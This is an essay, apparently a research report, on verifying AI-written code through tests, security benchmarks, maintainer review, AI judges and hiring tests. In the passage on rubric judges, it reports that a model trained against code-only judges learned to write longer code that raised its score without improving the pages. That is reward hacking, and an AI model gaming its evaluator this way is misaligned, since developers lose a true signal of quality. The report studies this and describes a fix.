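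A programmer can test for this by signing in as customer 7 and asking for customer 8's orders. But the same rule applies to invoices, refunds and any page added later, and each needs its own test. The rule also has exceptions. Support staff may need to see everyone's orders, and perhaps the delivery company should see addresses but not prices. Programmers can't write tests for these exceptions until someone decides who may see what.

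The LSCBench results follow this pattern. Across the six models, 34% of attempts at memory-safety tasks produced code that was working and secure, compared with 18% for access control. Only 3 of 126 attempts succeeded on tasks where the program must refuse to fetch certain addresses, such as those of machines inside a company's own network, and only 1 of 144 succeeded where it must withhold sensitive information. (These counts are calculated from the published percentages.) Wu and colleagues explain that checking the length of a list is part of writing code carefully, while a rule about who may see which data depends on how people will use and attack the finished program.

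That is probably right, but some of these security tests may be unfair in the same way as some SWE-bench tests, because the task description doesn't specify which data is confidential.

### Newer models and security reminders

Newer models write more secure code. Santos de Moura and colleagues ran CWEval on 32 models, covering successive versions from seven companies. In every family, the newest flagship produced code that both worked and was secure more often than the first did.

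The gap between the percentage of programs that worked and the percentage that both worked and were secure fell from about 31 points for GPT-4o to 13 for GPT-5.6 Sol. For Google's models, it fell only from about 31 points for Gemini 1.5 Pro to 28 for Gemini 3.1 Pro, but this understates their progress. Far more of the newer model's programs worked, and the share of working programs that were insecure fell from about 45% to 30%.

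Progress was uneven across types of flaw. Nearly every model still produced code that writes users' text into log files unchanged, which lets an attacker forge log entries. Some newer models introduced flaws that their predecessors had avoided. For a text-search task, earlier flagships from Google, OpenAI and DeepSeek wrote a plain search, while the newest ones wrote code that accepts complex search patterns. An attacker can submit a pattern that uses up the computer's time.

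Agents have improved on larger tasks too. The best secure score on Endor Labs' ranking was 24.0% in April 2026 and, according to the software company Uvik, 29.0% by August. The rise came after Endor Labs wrote, early in 2026, that agents were not getting better at writing safe code.

Reminding a model about security used to help only slightly. In CWEval, a one-sentence instruction raised the share of working and secure programs from 44.5% to 48.2% for GPT-4o mini, but lowered it for Llama 3.1 70B, which also wrote fewer working programs. The SusVibes agents had a general reminder from the start. When Zhao and colleagues also named the exact type of weakness to avoid, the secure share rose from 11.8% to 15.1%, or about six more tasks, and the working share fell from 57.0% to 55.4%. Having the agent first pick the likely weaknesses from a list lowered the working share more, to 50.0%, with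 a secure share of 14.5%.

A security reminder has a much larger effect on newer models. Wu and colleagues added one sentence to every LSCBench task, asking for code that was secure as well as functional.

| Model | Worked, without and with the reminder | Worked and was secure, without and with the reminder |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 89.1%, 87.6% | 24.7%, 46.2% |
| GLM-5.3 | 87.1%, 87.6% | 21.3%, 38.2% |
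| Qwen3.8-Max | 89.3%, 91.8% | 22.0%, 37.6% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 73.6%, 70.4% | 18.0%, 19.1% |

The reminder reduced functionality little or not at all for three of the four models, so they were evidently already able to use safer methods but had not been doing so. Even with the reminder, nearly half of GPT-5.6 Sol's working programs were insecure. The reminder hardly helped when the agent first had to work out which data to withhold or which addresses to refuse.

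Training a model to write secure code can reduce how often its programs work, and by more than a reminder about security does. Peng and colleagues tested an older model, CodeLlama, before and after training with a method called SafeCoder. SafeCoder's developers had tested function and security on separate tasks and reported much safer code with no loss of function. On CWEval, the share of programs that worked halved after training, from 30.8% to 15.4%, and the proportion of working programs that were insecure stayed at about half. Peng and colleagues suspect that the model had learned to avoid writing security-sensitive code.

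The security of a model's code also depends on the tools it builds on. In *The Security Decisions Claude Code and Codex Make*, Ong and Vikati (2026) had two agents build the same web application and ran 33 attacks on the results. The scores depended mostly on which framework the agent had used. Santos de Moura and colleagues found a similar effect with signed tokens, which prove to a website who a visitor is. In Go, 73% of working programs checked the signature insecurely because they accepted any of several signing methods. The figure for Python was 4%, because its library won't read a token until the programmer names the method. A database library that accepted only parameterised queries would protect the shop's search form in the same way.

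## What human reviewers catch, and at what cost

A maintainer who reads a patch before merging it can catch some of the design and security problems that tests miss. But reviewers also miss problems and disagree with one another, and they now have far more code to read because of AI.

### How a reviewer judges a pull request

When an author opens a pull request, the author or a routing tool picks one or more reviewers. The reviewers see a description and the changeset, the list of lines the patch adds and removes. A reviewer comments on particular lines, the author answers or revises, and this continues until the reviewer approves the patch or somebody closes it. According to *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (Newman, Bird and colleagues, 2026), the goals of this process include finding defects, improving the code, learning from each other, keeping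 track of what is changing, and coming to share responsibility for the result. Of these goals, a test suite helps mainly with finding defects.

Suppose the shop's programmer submits a patch to raise the sales tax from 20% to 22% but updates only three of the five copies of the rule. The tests pass. The reviewer sees three edited lines, all correct. She doesn't see the two forgotten copies because they are in files the patch doesn't change. If she knows that refunds include tax, she will ask where the program calculates it, but if she joined last month, she will probably approve the patch.

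She can therefore catch this mistake only if she knows something about the program that the changeset doesn't show. One developer whom Newman and colleagues interviewed described a similar miss in a mail program. An AI-written patch fixed the intended problem but would have broken the way nearly everyone viewed their mail, and the team noticed only after merging it.

### What maintainers said about patches that had passed

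METR's March 2026 study, cited earlier for its evidence on false rejection, mainly measured how many passing patches a maintainer would accept. METR recruited two active maintainers from scikit-learn, one from Sphinx (a documentation generator) and one from pytest (a testing framework). These three projects account for 95 of the 500 tasks in SWE-bench Verified.

The maintainers reviewed 296 patches written by Claude Sonnet 3.5, 3.7 and 4.5, Claude Opus 4 and GPT-5, along with 47 of the original human patches, which METR picked at random. METR put each patch into a private copy of the project as it had stood at the time, removed leftover debugging files, and didn't reveal who had written it. The maintainers knew that the patches had passed tests and that people had written some of them. For each patch, they decided whether to accept it or request changes, gave their main reason for any refusal,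 and estimated how far along it was towards being ready to merge.

The maintainers would have merged 32 of the 47 human patches, or 68%. METR treats this as the highest score anyone could expect from these reviewers and divides the models' results by it. For example, if maintainers would merge a model's patches on 34% of tasks, METR reports 34/68, or 50%.

The models' patches passed the tests much more often than maintainers would have merged them. The gap averaged 34.9 percentage points before the adjustment and 24.2 after it, with a standard error of 2.7. Those two gaps together imply roughly these averages:

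| Outcome, averaged over the five models | Share of tasks |
|---|---|
| The patch passes the tests | 58% |
| A maintainer would merge it | 23% |
| The same, divided by the 68% baseline | 33% |

Even after the adjustment, then, maintainers would have turned away a little over 40% of the passing patches. METR calls this roughly half.

The standard error leaves out the uncertainty in the baseline. With only 47 human patches, the true acceptance rate could plausibly be anywhere from 54% to 80%, which would put the adjusted gap between about 16 and 29 points, still large at the low end.

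### Why they refused

Maintainers rejected some patches because they didn't fix the issue, had bugs, or broke other code. These are false acceptances in the ordinary sense, since a better test suite could have caught them. Other rejected patches worked but were verbose or ignored the project's conventions, and more tests of behaviour would not have caught these problems.

The mix of problems varied by model. Claude 3.7 Sonnet passed the tests far more often than Claude 3.5 Sonnet, but maintainers also found more passing patches that didn't solve the problem. Claude Opus 4 got only slightly more patches accepted than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, although many more of its patches passed the tests and had only quality problems. Claude Sonnet 4.5 improved mainly on quality. GPT-5's code quality was well below that of the Anthropic models.

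The adjusted gap also varied by project. It was 18.3 points for scikit-learn, 23.3 for Sphinx and 43.1 for pytest. Sphinx and pytest had one maintainer each, so the difference could come from the projects or from one person being stricter than another.

METR also converted both kinds of result into a time horizon, the length of task (in human working time) that a model completes in half of its attempts. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, this was about 50 minutes based on the tests and 8 minutes based on the maintainers' judgments. These numbers are rough because SWE-bench Verified contains few long tasks.

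The evidence on whether the gap is growing is weak. The share of patches that maintainers would merge rose 9.6 points a year more slowly than the share that passed (standard error 5.5). Among models that were the best available at release, the difference shrinks to 4.1 points (standard error 12.1). In scikit-learn, the share that maintainers would merge rose faster than the share that passed.

### How far the METR result carries

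An agent in this study had one attempt and never saw the maintainers' comments. A human contributor normally gets the comments, fixes the problems and resubmits. The human patches in the baseline had already been through that process. METR therefore doesn't claim that the models were incapable of writing acceptable patches, and expects that better instructions would fix many of the quality problems.

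The review was also somewhat artificial. The projects' automated checks don't run on such old versions of the code, so maintainers reviewed the patches without them. Maintainers may also have recognised some of the human patches, which their projects had merged years earlier. That would raise the baseline and make the AI patches look worse. In the agents' favour, METR told maintainers to overlook missing tests, which they would normally expect a contributor to write.

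The study is good evidence that a test score can greatly overstate how much of an agent's work a project would accept. But its newest model is Claude Sonnet 4.5, from 2025, and models have improved a great deal since, so the study doesn't measure the gap for current models.

METR had made the same comparison in 2025 on 18 harder tasks, with patches from a single model. Its own staff reviewed the patches knowing that an AI had written them, and the study had no human baseline. The March study is more reliable on all these points, but its tasks are much smaller. The human patches changed about 17 lines on average, compared with over 500 in the earlier study. Reviewers can find more to object to in a longer patch, so the gap could well be wider on large changes.

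### Reviewers as partial verifiers

The 68% figure reflects the reviewers as well as the patches. The projects had merged all 47 human patches, yet maintainers of the same projects would now have sent back 15 of them. Perhaps the new reviewers had different tastes, or the projects' standards had risen. The original reviewers may also have known something from the discussion at the time that favored a patch. METR's design can't distinguish between these explanations, and it didn't have the same person judge the same patch twice.

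Most of the disagreement over the human patches seems to have been about finishing touches. On average, maintainers rated these patches as 90% of the way to being ready, and they rated about 85% of them at 80% or higher. Finishing touches don't explain why so many AI patches failed, because even when METR counted AI patches rated at 80% or higher as successful, the models' scores were still only about half as high as their test scores.

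Reviewers also let bad code through. This is harder to measure than false rejection because nobody has a record of the bugs that everyone missed. Newman and colleagues surveyed developers at a large software company, and 27% said that code they reviewed was subtly incorrect at least half the time, a figure that reflects only the mistakes they noticed. Forty percent thought this had become more common since AI began writing code, while 26% thought it had become less common.

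Code that reads well can be especially misleading. In a survey by New Relic, technology leaders rated AI-written code above their own people's code when it arrived for review, praising its clean structure, consistent style and few obvious bugs. Help Net Security's *Senior engineers are spending their week cleaning up AI-generated code* reports that the same survey found nearly twice as many critical problems in running AI code as in human code that colleagues had reviewed. Most teams also said they often shipped AI code without checking it line by line, so skipped reviews may explain some of the difference. New Relic sells software for monitoring programs in use, and it benefits if companies believe that problems appear only after release. The figures are weak evidence, but it is plausible that reviewers miss such problems, because they read the source and many faults depend on how much traffic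 the program gets, what other systems send it, or two things happening at once.

AI has also removed a shortcut for reviewers, who used to be able to skim a careful colleague's patch and read a newcomer's closely. One developer told Newman and colleagues that he now has to read every pull request as though an intern had written it, because he can't tell how much attention the author gave it.

### Three times the patches, half again the reviewers

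*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 developers at a mid-sized software company from January 2024 to April 2026. In June 2025 the company's chief technology officer set the goal of doubling merged pull requests per engineer within a year. The company paid for AI tools without limits and reached the goal in the tenth month. By then AI was writing about 90% of the company's pull requests.

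The number of pull requests had grown to 3.1 times its early-2025 level, but the number of people reviewing them had grown only to 1.5 times, so each reviewer had about twice as many. The share of pull requests that a person reviewed fell from 89% to 68%, and the share in which a reviewer wrote a comment fell from 39% to 21%. The share that an AI tool reviewed rose from about 19% to 84%.

These percentages understate the change because they apply to a much larger total. The table converts them into approximate counts per 100 pull requests in early 2025, assuming all the figures describe the same two periods.

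| What human reviewers did | Early 2025 | April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Wrote at least one comment | 39 | 65 |
| Approved without comment | 50 | 150 |
| Did not review | 11 | 100 |
| All pull requests | 100 | about 310 |

So people were not doing less careful reviewing than before. The typical reviewer still wrote comments on about three pull requests a month. Almost all the extra code went through on a silent approval or without any human review, and the number of pull requests that no person had reviewed was about nine times as high. (A silent approval isn't always careless, since a small correct patch may need no comment.)

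Quality did not obviously collapse at the company. The share of pull requests that undid an earlier one fell slightly, and developers who merged AI-written code were no more likely to follow it with a bug fix than with a new feature. He et al. take this as evidence against a sudden drop, which seems right. It is much weaker evidence that the missing reviews didn't matter, because somebody has to notice a fault before undoing a change, and that may take years.

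Reviewing AI-written code also took longer. After the company set its goal, AI-written pull requests took about 20% longer to go from first human review to merge than other pull requests of similar size by the same author in the same month. They drew about 9% more human comments but no more rounds of revision. The company's own labels determined which pull requests counted as AI-written, and those may have been harder in ways the comparison didn't adjust for.

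### What reviewers say about the load

The survey by Newman and colleagues covers many more people but relies on their impressions. It had 2,590 usable responses from developers who had recently commented on code. The researchers also interviewed 24 developers, most of whom had heavy review loads. The typical respondent spent 6 to 10 hours a week on reviews, and 56% said keeping up had become harder, while 22% said it had become easier.

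The most common complaint was patch size. Of the respondents, 47% said that the patches they reviewed were too large at least half the time, and 35% said that at least half the time they hadn't reviewed as thoroughly as they wanted. Respondents also reported a change in how well authors could explain their own changes, with 49% saying authors had become less able to and 26% saying the opposite. One interviewee recalled asking an author why he had done something. The author replied that the AI had done it and he had left it that way.

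The survey had a response rate of about 9%, and people with a grievance may have been more likely to answer. The interview and survey results also differed on some points. Interviewees complained that authors ignored their comments, whereas survey respondents more often said this had become rarer. Newman and colleagues suggest that people who review a lot see more of the worst cases.

Open-source maintainers have a different problem, because anyone can send them a patch. In October 2026 the Linux Foundation published a survey about AI's effect on open-source projects. Carter (2026) summarises the results for the Foundation in *Navigating Open Source Software Development in the Generative AI Era*. Respondents estimated that 25% of incoming pull requests were low-quality AI output, rising to 31% on projects with more than 50 contributors. On those large projects, 64% of maintainers said AI-assisted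 contributions had lengthened reviews, and burnout had replaced code quality as their main worry.

Help Net Security's *AI slop is piling up highest on the biggest open-source projects* (2026) gives the sample as only 234 contributors and maintainers, and the 25% is an estimate by respondents, not a count. Contributors described themselves quite differently. Of those who used AI, 61% said they checked its code line by line and tested it fully before submitting it, and only 5% reported little or no checking. Both accounts could be true if a few careless people submit many patches, but some contributors are probably also overstating their care.

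### Moving the work back to the author

Reviewers' time is scarcest when authors can produce a patch in minutes, so many of the remedies make authors do more before review. In the survey by Newman and colleagues, the most popular of 14 measures that didn't centre on AI tools was expecting authors to review their own patch first. The second was telling reviewers the patch's purpose and the reasons for particular decisions. Some teams refuse patches above a certain size.

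Open-source projects have begun to write down such expectations. Carter reports that 35% of projects have a policy permitting AI-assisted contributions. Of the existing policies, 76% make the contributor responsible for testing the code and reading it line by line. A project can't easily check that contributors do this, but a maintainer can at least reject a patch whose author can't explain it.

The flood of bad submissions may be temporary. In 2025 Daniel Stenberg, who leads curl, a widely used data transfer tool, said that worthless AI-written security reports were overwhelming the project. Help Net Security reports that by April 2026 he had stopped getting them, and that curl was receiving a growing number of good reports, nearly all written with AI's help. This evidence comes from one project and concerns security reports rather than patches, but it suggests that some of the burden came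 from weak models or careless use of them.

### Rubrics and AI judges

AI that can write code may also be able to review it. An AI judge that only gives a program a mark out of ten tends to be inconsistent, so developers often give it a rubric, a list of specific points to check and score separately. *The Verification Horizon* describes how the Qwen team did this for web pages, which can look terrible even when they run without errors.

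The study used 671 tasks and eight models. For each task, the judge read the source code, looked at screenshots and got a checklist with an average of 26 points. Over a third of the points were about whether the page worked, and the rest were mostly about content, appearance, layout and ease of use. The checklists also helped human graders agree with one another more often, partly by making them less likely to favour a page that looked impressive but didn't work.

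The AI judges ranked the eight models much as people did. Their rankings had a Kendall correlation of 0.71 or 0.79 with the human ranking, depending on the judge, so each judge put 24 or 25 of the 28 pairs of models in the same order as people did.

Agreement on individual "battles", presumably head-to-head comparisons of two models' pages, was only 34% to 41%. This is compatible with the ranking result, because a ranking averages over hundreds of tasks and many of the judge's mistakes cancel out. That is good enough for a developer choosing between two models, but a maintainer has to decide about one particular patch, where the judge's mistakes don't cancel.

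The various judges agreed closely, but all of them were Qwen models and may share the same biases. A bias toward longer code became obvious in training. When the team rewarded a model for high scores from judges that looked only at code and fixed screenshots, the model learned to write longer and longer code, which raised its score without making the pages better.

### A judge that uses the program

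The Qwen team's answer was a judge that operates the page:

1. An AI model reads the task and information about the page, then writes a complete list of actions, such as filling in a form or opening a menu.
2. A program carries out those actions in a real browser and records what happens.
3. Another AI model looks at frames from the recording, along with the source code, and scores them against the checklist.

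Longer code alone stopped raising the score, because the score now depended on what the page did. The model's answers stayed stable in length during training, and its test scores ended up higher than with the other judges. In a separate experiment, the team had a model attempt each task four times and trained it on the attempts the judge preferred. The model's score on the team's own human-graded benchmark rose from 78 to 84.

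A judge of this kind could catch some of the problems that got past the tests in earlier examples. If it opened the customer export in the office's spreadsheet program, it would see "JosÃ©", but somebody would have to tell it which program the office uses. The Qwen judge also plans all its actions in advance to save time and avoid accumulating errors, so it can't follow up on something odd halfway through. Because it tests web pages, it reveals little about whether five copies of a tax rule will cause trouble next year.

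### AI code reviewers

AI tools that read patches and comment on them are already widely used. In the survey by Newman and colleagues, 82% of respondents had used AI for review, and 93% had seen comments from an AI review bot on patches they were reviewing. Of those who had used AI for review, 78% said it had improved the quality of their reviews and 68% said it had made them faster. They mostly used it to help understand patches, and only about one in four had let it post comments without checking them.

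The same people reported plenty of faults.

| Problem with AI review | Share who had it at least half the time |
|---|---|
| AI comments missed some important issues | 54% |
| Comments were too long or complicated | 53% |
| Comments were nitpicking | 42% |
| Comments were inaccurate | 35% |
| The AI lacked unwritten knowledge about the project | 32% |

These are opinions about many different tools, so they can't show how often AI reviewers are right. A proper measurement would give AI and human reviewers the same patches, containing faults known to the researchers, and count what each caught and wrongly flagged. He and colleagues note that such research on automated reviewers is only beginning.

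A mistaken comment from an AI reviewer can also do harm. One interviewee had seen authors change correct code to satisfy comments that sounded reasonable but made no sense. But 45% of survey respondents said that AI comments got no reaction from the author at least half the time.

AI review hasn't solved the problem of volume either. People who used AI for reviewing found it slightly harder to keep up than people who didn't. The most likely explanation is that developers with too much to review turn to AI, so the result doesn't show that the tools add work. But if the tools had removed most of the burden, their users should have had less trouble keeping up.

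An AI reviewer may also miss the same problems as the AI that wrote the code. If neither has been told that refunds include tax, the review won't catch code that leaves the tax out. One team in the interviews gives the same project instructions to the agents that write and review its code. This makes the code more consistent, but if the instructions contain a mistake, the writing agent will follow it and the reviewing agent will approve the result. Using a different model, or asking one agent to look only for security problems, might help, though some developers found that several agents reported the same issues.

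People may also check less carefully once an AI has reviewed the code. Forty-six percent of respondents worried at least half the time that their own review had been insufficient after relying on AI. Developers could suggest measures that had helped with the other kinds of problem, but not with this one.

### Who decides

Organisations disagree about whether people should review code. Newman and colleagues quote an instruction from the software company StrongDM that humans must not review its code. Guidelines from Debian, a large open-source project, and OWASP, a security organisation, by contrast, require a person to review every pull request.

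The argument for dropping human review is strongest where the requirements are complete and someone can check the result in other ways. Few people would insist on reading a program that converts between two well-documented file formats if it had passed an extensive independent test suite and a mistake would do little harm. The company that He and colleagues studied cut back on human review for months without a visible rise in changes being undone.

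It is weakest where the right answer depends on a decision that nobody has made yet. In the Matplotlib case, researchers couldn't say whether it was wrong for a reloaded figure to lose its link to the drawing window. A maintainer can settle the question, because maintainers decide what Matplotlib is supposed to do. A better AI reviewer might predict her decision more accurately, but the question has no right answer until she decides or lets the AI decide for her.

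Many review decisions are of this kind, such as whether support staff may see every customer's orders, whether a rare bug is worth delaying a release for, and whether the project wants a feature at all. The last question has become more pressing. In the survey by Newman and colleagues, 56% of respondents said they now spent more effort checking that a patch addressed the right problem, and 15% disagreed. One interviewee often finds that AI-written patches include code the author never asked for, which somebody has to maintain once the project merges it.

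Writing such decisions down would let AI reviewers apply many of them, and developers in the survey rated this among the more useful measures. If the shop's instructions included the rule that refunds use the amount the customer paid, an agent could check every patch against it. But one interviewee found that agents applied some documented decisions more strictly than anyone had intended, so someone still has to notice when an exception is reasonable.

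Responsibility is harder to hand over than knowledge. When a merged patch exposes customers' orders, the company needs a person who can explain why it accepted the patch, decide what to tell the customers, and repair the damage. That person needs to understand the program, and many developers get much of that understanding by reviewing others' changes. One interviewee built a code-review agent but was reluctant to let it run by itself because reviewing is his main way of knowing what is happening in the product.

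He et al. recommend that companies decide in advance which pull requests may skip human review, and keep a record of the code that no person has read.

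## What passing tests shows about a programmer's skill

Tests and code reviews evaluate a particular program, but employers and AI developers usually want to know about its author. Suppose an applicant for a job at the online shop writes a program that passes every hidden test. The shop might conclude that the program works, that the applicant can solve similar problems, or that the applicant is a good software engineer.

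Concluding that a program works because it passes its tests depends only on how good the tests are. Concluding that the applicant can solve such problems also requires that they wrote the program without help and didn't just get lucky. An applicant who can solve half of all such problems has a 50% chance of solving one, but only a 3% chance of solving five in a row, so solving a handful of new problems under supervision is fairly good evidence. Concluding that the applicant would be good at the job requires that people who are good at these problems also tend to be good at the rest of the work. Setting more problems of the same kind can't establish that. It requires finding out what the job involves and comparing test results with how well people do it.

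### What good software engineers do

Chess has objective criteria for identifying experts, but Baltes and Diehl (2018) point out in *Towards a Theory of Software Development Expertise* that comparable measures are hard to find for software development. Researchers have therefore often asked programmers what makes a colleague good.

Li, Ko and Zhu (2015), in *What Makes A Great Software Engineer?*, interviewed 59 experienced engineers at Microsoft and listed 54 attributes of great engineers. Li, Ko and Begel (2019), in *What distinguishes great software engineers?*, then asked 1,926 of the company's engineers, for each attribute, whether a developer who lacked it could still be great.

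Attention to coding details, such as error handling, memory use, speed and style, ranked first among the attributes in the survey, and 63 percent of respondents said that nobody could be a great developer without it. Tests can check much of this, so the result partly supports employers who rely on them. Tests show less about several other highly ranked attributes, such as giving colleagues honest information, changing one's mind when new facts arrive, and making trade-offs that suit the business. As a group, attributes related to decision-making ranked highest, just ahead of attributes of the software itself, and those related to teammates ranked lowest.

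These are opinions from one company, collected in 2014 and 2015. The question also identifies what a great engineer needs, which may be something every competent engineer has.

The engineers disagreed about whether a great developer plans for the distant future or gets something working quickly. Li and colleagues suggest that both can be right, depending on how hard the code would be to fix later. A company can fix a bug more easily in software it runs on its own servers than in software that customers have installed. The same shortcut can therefore be sensible in one product and careless in another, even if the code passes the same tests in both.

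Baltes and Diehl surveyed 335 developers in three groups. They asked the second and third groups, 213 people in all, to name the three most important tasks an expert should be good at. Designing the software's architecture came up 95 times, writing code 91 times, and analysing and understanding requirements 52 times. A hidden-test problem mostly exercises the second of these, because the problem statement supplies the requirements and the program is too short to need much architecture. (The respondents were nearly all men, and the researchers found them through open-source projects and a programming forum.)

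Employers can't simply count years of experience instead of using tests, because earlier research cited by Baltes and Diehl found that length of experience is only weakly related to job performance after the first two years. Practice aimed at improvement, with feedback from somebody who can judge the result, seems to matter more. When Baltes and Diehl's respondents described how they kept track of their own work, they mentioned review by colleagues most often. Tests give faster feedback, but a programmer who learned only from tests would not find out that a design was confusing.

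### Knowledge that is not in the code

Some of what a good programmer knows concerns one particular program. In *Programming as Theory Building* (1985), the Danish computer scientist Peter Naur argued that the main aim of programming is for the programmers to build a theory of how the program solves the problem at hand, and that producing the program text is secondary. A programmer who has such a theory can explain why the program is built as it is and see how a new requirement would fit in.

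His main example involves a compiler that group A had written and group B set out to extend. Group B was highly motivated and had the full program text and documentation. In several major cases, though, it ignored facilities that the compiler already had and that the documentation discussed at length, and proposed patches that would have destroyed the design's power and simplicity. Members of group A spotted the problem instantly and suggested simple solutions within the existing structure.

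Naur says that a program dies when the team that holds its theory breaks up. People may keep running a dead program and getting useful results from it. Its death becomes visible only when someone asks for a change and nobody can respond intelligently. A dead program can therefore pass all its tests, so passing them is no evidence that anyone still understands the program.

One case can't show how common this is, and group A may simply have had better programmers. But the same thing happens on a small scale in the shop, where only a reviewer who knows that refunds include tax will ask about the missing change. Even an excellent engineer lacks that knowledge on the first day. A hiring test could at best measure how well an applicant acquires such knowledge, and a contest problem is hardly designed to do even that, because the contestant can hold the whole program in mind and throw it away afterwards.

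### Contest winners at Google

Peter Norvig, an AI researcher at Google, said in a talk that the company had applied machine learning to its hiring. According to *Berksons paradox* (2015), he said that winning programming contests had turned out to be "a negative factor for performing well on the job". He suggested that winners are used to producing a solution quickly and moving on, while people who take more care do better in the job.

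The remark has circulated for years as evidence against hiring contest winners, but the study behind it was weak. Furrow (2017), in *No, programming competitions don't produce bad engineers*, traces it to a model that a team at Google built in the mid-2000s to find out which features of employees went with good performance. Furrow says the model recorded only whether someone had taken part in contests, so a champion and a person who had done badly in a minor regional round looked the same. The features were also related to one another, and in such a model a single feature's score can be misleading. (Furrow used to lead the engineering of Google's own contest, so he has a stake in the matter, and he admits that part of his account is hearsay.)

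Norvig has since withdrawn the claim, writing in an online comment that the correlation had appeared in a small early data set and disappeared when Google gathered more data.

Even a real negative correlation between contest skill and job skill among employees would not have shown that contest skill is bad for the job, because the way a company hires can produce that correlation. Suppose 400 people apply to a company. Half have high contest skill, half have high job skill, and the two skills are unrelated. The company hires everyone who is high in at least one of them.

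| Applicants | Contest skill | Job skill | Hired? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | high | high | yes |
| 100 | high | low | yes |
| 100 | low | high | yes |
| 100 | low | low | no |

The company hires 200 people with high contest skill, half of whom are good at the job. It also hires 100 people without contest skill, all of whom are good at the job, because they would not have been hired otherwise. A manager who looked only at employees would conclude that people with high contest skill make worse engineers, although contest skill made no difference among the applicants.

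The same thing can happen even when contest skill is a sign of being good at the job. Suppose 60% of applicants with high contest skill are good at the job, compared with 40% of the others. Under the same hiring rule, 60% of the hires with high contest skill are good at the job, compared with 100% of the other hires. Statisticians call this effect Berkson's paradox.

*Norvig's claim that programming competitions correlate negatively* (2015) reproduces the negative correlation in a simulation where contest skill and job skill vary continuously and are slightly positively correlated overall. The correlation among employees stays positive if the company hires perfectly, but turns negative if it gives contests too much weight, as Google may well have done. Furrow recalls that Google hired him as an intern after one phone interview, when he had a physics degree, a good contest result and no experience.

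There is very little evidence on whether contest results predict job performance. In a better study, a company would hire people without looking at their contest results and later compare those results with their work. Few companies would want to do this, since they would have to hire some people they expected to do badly.

### Interviews in front of a whiteboard

Many companies set applicants a short programming problem and watch them solve it, often on a whiteboard. In *Does Stress Impact Technical Interview Performance* (2020), Behroozi and colleagues randomly assigned 48 computer science students to solve a problem either in front of an interviewer or in private. Being watched cut performance by more than half, and the students who were watched also showed more stress.

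This undermines even the second of the three conclusions, because an applicant who fails under observation may be able to solve the problem alone. The error could also affect some groups more than others. Help Net Security's *Tech sector job interviews test performance anxiety rather than competence at coding* reports that all the women who took the public interview failed and all those who took the private one passed. The researchers said they would need a larger sample to draw firm conclusions.

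The study didn't track how participants later performed in jobs, so it doesn't show that private interviews choose better engineers. Some jobs involve thinking under pressure in front of others. Private interviews also lose what an interviewer learns from hearing an applicant reason aloud. Behroozi, Parnin and Brown (2022) later studied a compromise in which applicants work alone and record their screen while talking through the solution.

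Help Net Security reports that many applicants spend weeks or months training for the interview rather than for the job. A high score may therefore reflect their preparation more than their engineering skill.

### Learning with an AI assistant

An applicant or employee who uses AI can hand in a working program without being able to solve the problem themselves. *How AI Impacts Skill Formation* (Shen and Tamkin, 2026) describes an experiment at the AI developer Anthropic that studied what programmers learn in this situation.

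Researchers recruited 52 programmers who used Python regularly but did not know Trio, a library for running several operations at once. Everyone had up to 35 minutes to complete two small tasks with Trio, and half were allowed to use an AI assistant that could write correct code for both. Everyone then took a quiz without AI, in which they had to find errors, explain what code does, and answer questions about the ideas behind the library. A reviewer of AI-written code needs to be able to do all three.

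The group that used AI averaged 50% on the quiz, compared with 67% for the group that didn't, according to Techzine's *AI coding tools hinder skill development, research shows*. The AI group was not significantly faster. Shen and Tamkin attribute the other group's better learning to running into errors and fixing them without help.

Results varied widely within the AI group. The researchers watched recordings of the sessions and sorted the participants by how they used the assistant.

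| Use of the assistant | Average time | Average quiz score |
|---|---|---|
| Had it write code, then worked to understand the code | 24 min | 86% |
| Asked for code together with explanations | 24 min | 68% |
| Asked only about concepts | 22 min | 65% |
| Had it write everything | 19.5 min | 39% |
| Started alone, then relied on it more and more | 22 min | 35% |
| Had it find and fix errors repeatedly | 31 min | 24% |

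These averages are rough because about 26 people are spread over six rows. Participants also chose their own approach, so the curious ones may have learned more anyway. The comparison between the two main groups is stronger because participants were randomly assigned to them, but it covers only about an hour's work with an older model, GPT-4o, and a quiz taken right afterwards. InfoQ (2026) describes the participants as mostly junior, although more than half had been coding for at least seven years.

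*Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026) reports a similar pattern in other experiments, where AI help repeatedly raises people's performance on the task at hand while their later performance without it stays flat or falls. *When the Scaffold Stays On* cites a high-school mathematics experiment in which the effect depended on the design of the help. Ordinary access to ChatGPT raised practice grades by 48% and lowered grades on exams taken without AI by 17%, while a version that gave hints raised practice grades without that loss.

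*When the Scaffold Stays On* also looks for the effect in the records of 10,419 Codeforces users. The records don't show AI use directly, so the paper relies on signs such as solving more problems at the first attempt and retrying less often. After ChatGPT's release, users with more of these signs gained about 18 fewer points in contest rating, a difference equal to 6% of the average gain. But among recent entrants who reached the ICPC, where AI is banned, those whose practice had shifted more in this direction were on teams with somewhat higher scores. One explanation is that the qualifying rounds filter out people who use AI to replace practice rather than support it. The signs could also have other causes, such as choosing easier problems.

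Reviewers have traditionally learned to judge code by writing and debugging it. If new programmers hand that work to AI, a company could have plenty of working programs but fewer people who can tell which ones to merge. Programmers also use AI in areas where they have less experience to draw on when judging the results. *To Boldly Go Where No One Has Gone Before* (Choudhuri et al., 2026) reports that 37% of 331 Microsoft developers surveyed described using AI for work they previously couldn't do. The paper concludes that AI can supply skill faster than it can reliably judge its own work, and that developers have to supply the missing judgment.

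### Whether tests can train a model to be a good engineer

The three conclusions apply to AI models too, but the last one is harder to draw. Employers know from long experience roughly which abilities tend to go together in people, but a model's abilities may combine in unfamiliar ways. AI systems now outscore the best human contestants, while the maintainers in METR's study would have rejected many of the test-passing patches they saw from 2024 and 2025 models.

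VeriContest allows a cleaner comparison, using one model on one set of problems. GPT-5.5 wrote correct code for nearly all the contest problems but an adequate specification for little more than half. The model was far better at writing a program that passes than at stating exactly what should count as correct, even though the two skills are related.

When passing the tests is nearly all that success requires, as in programming contests, a model can learn almost all of the skill from training on test results. Experts still write the problems, but nobody has to show the model a good solution, and the model can become better than the people who wrote the tests. In other programming work, this training doesn't reward qualities that the tests miss, such as keeping a shop's tax rule in a single function.

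People can still add what the tests miss. An experienced programmer can write a test for the new tax rate, put "keep each business rule in one place" into a rubric, or reject the version with five copies in review. The developer can then train on any of these verdicts. An expert still supplies the judgement behind them, even if a machine applies it repeatedly.

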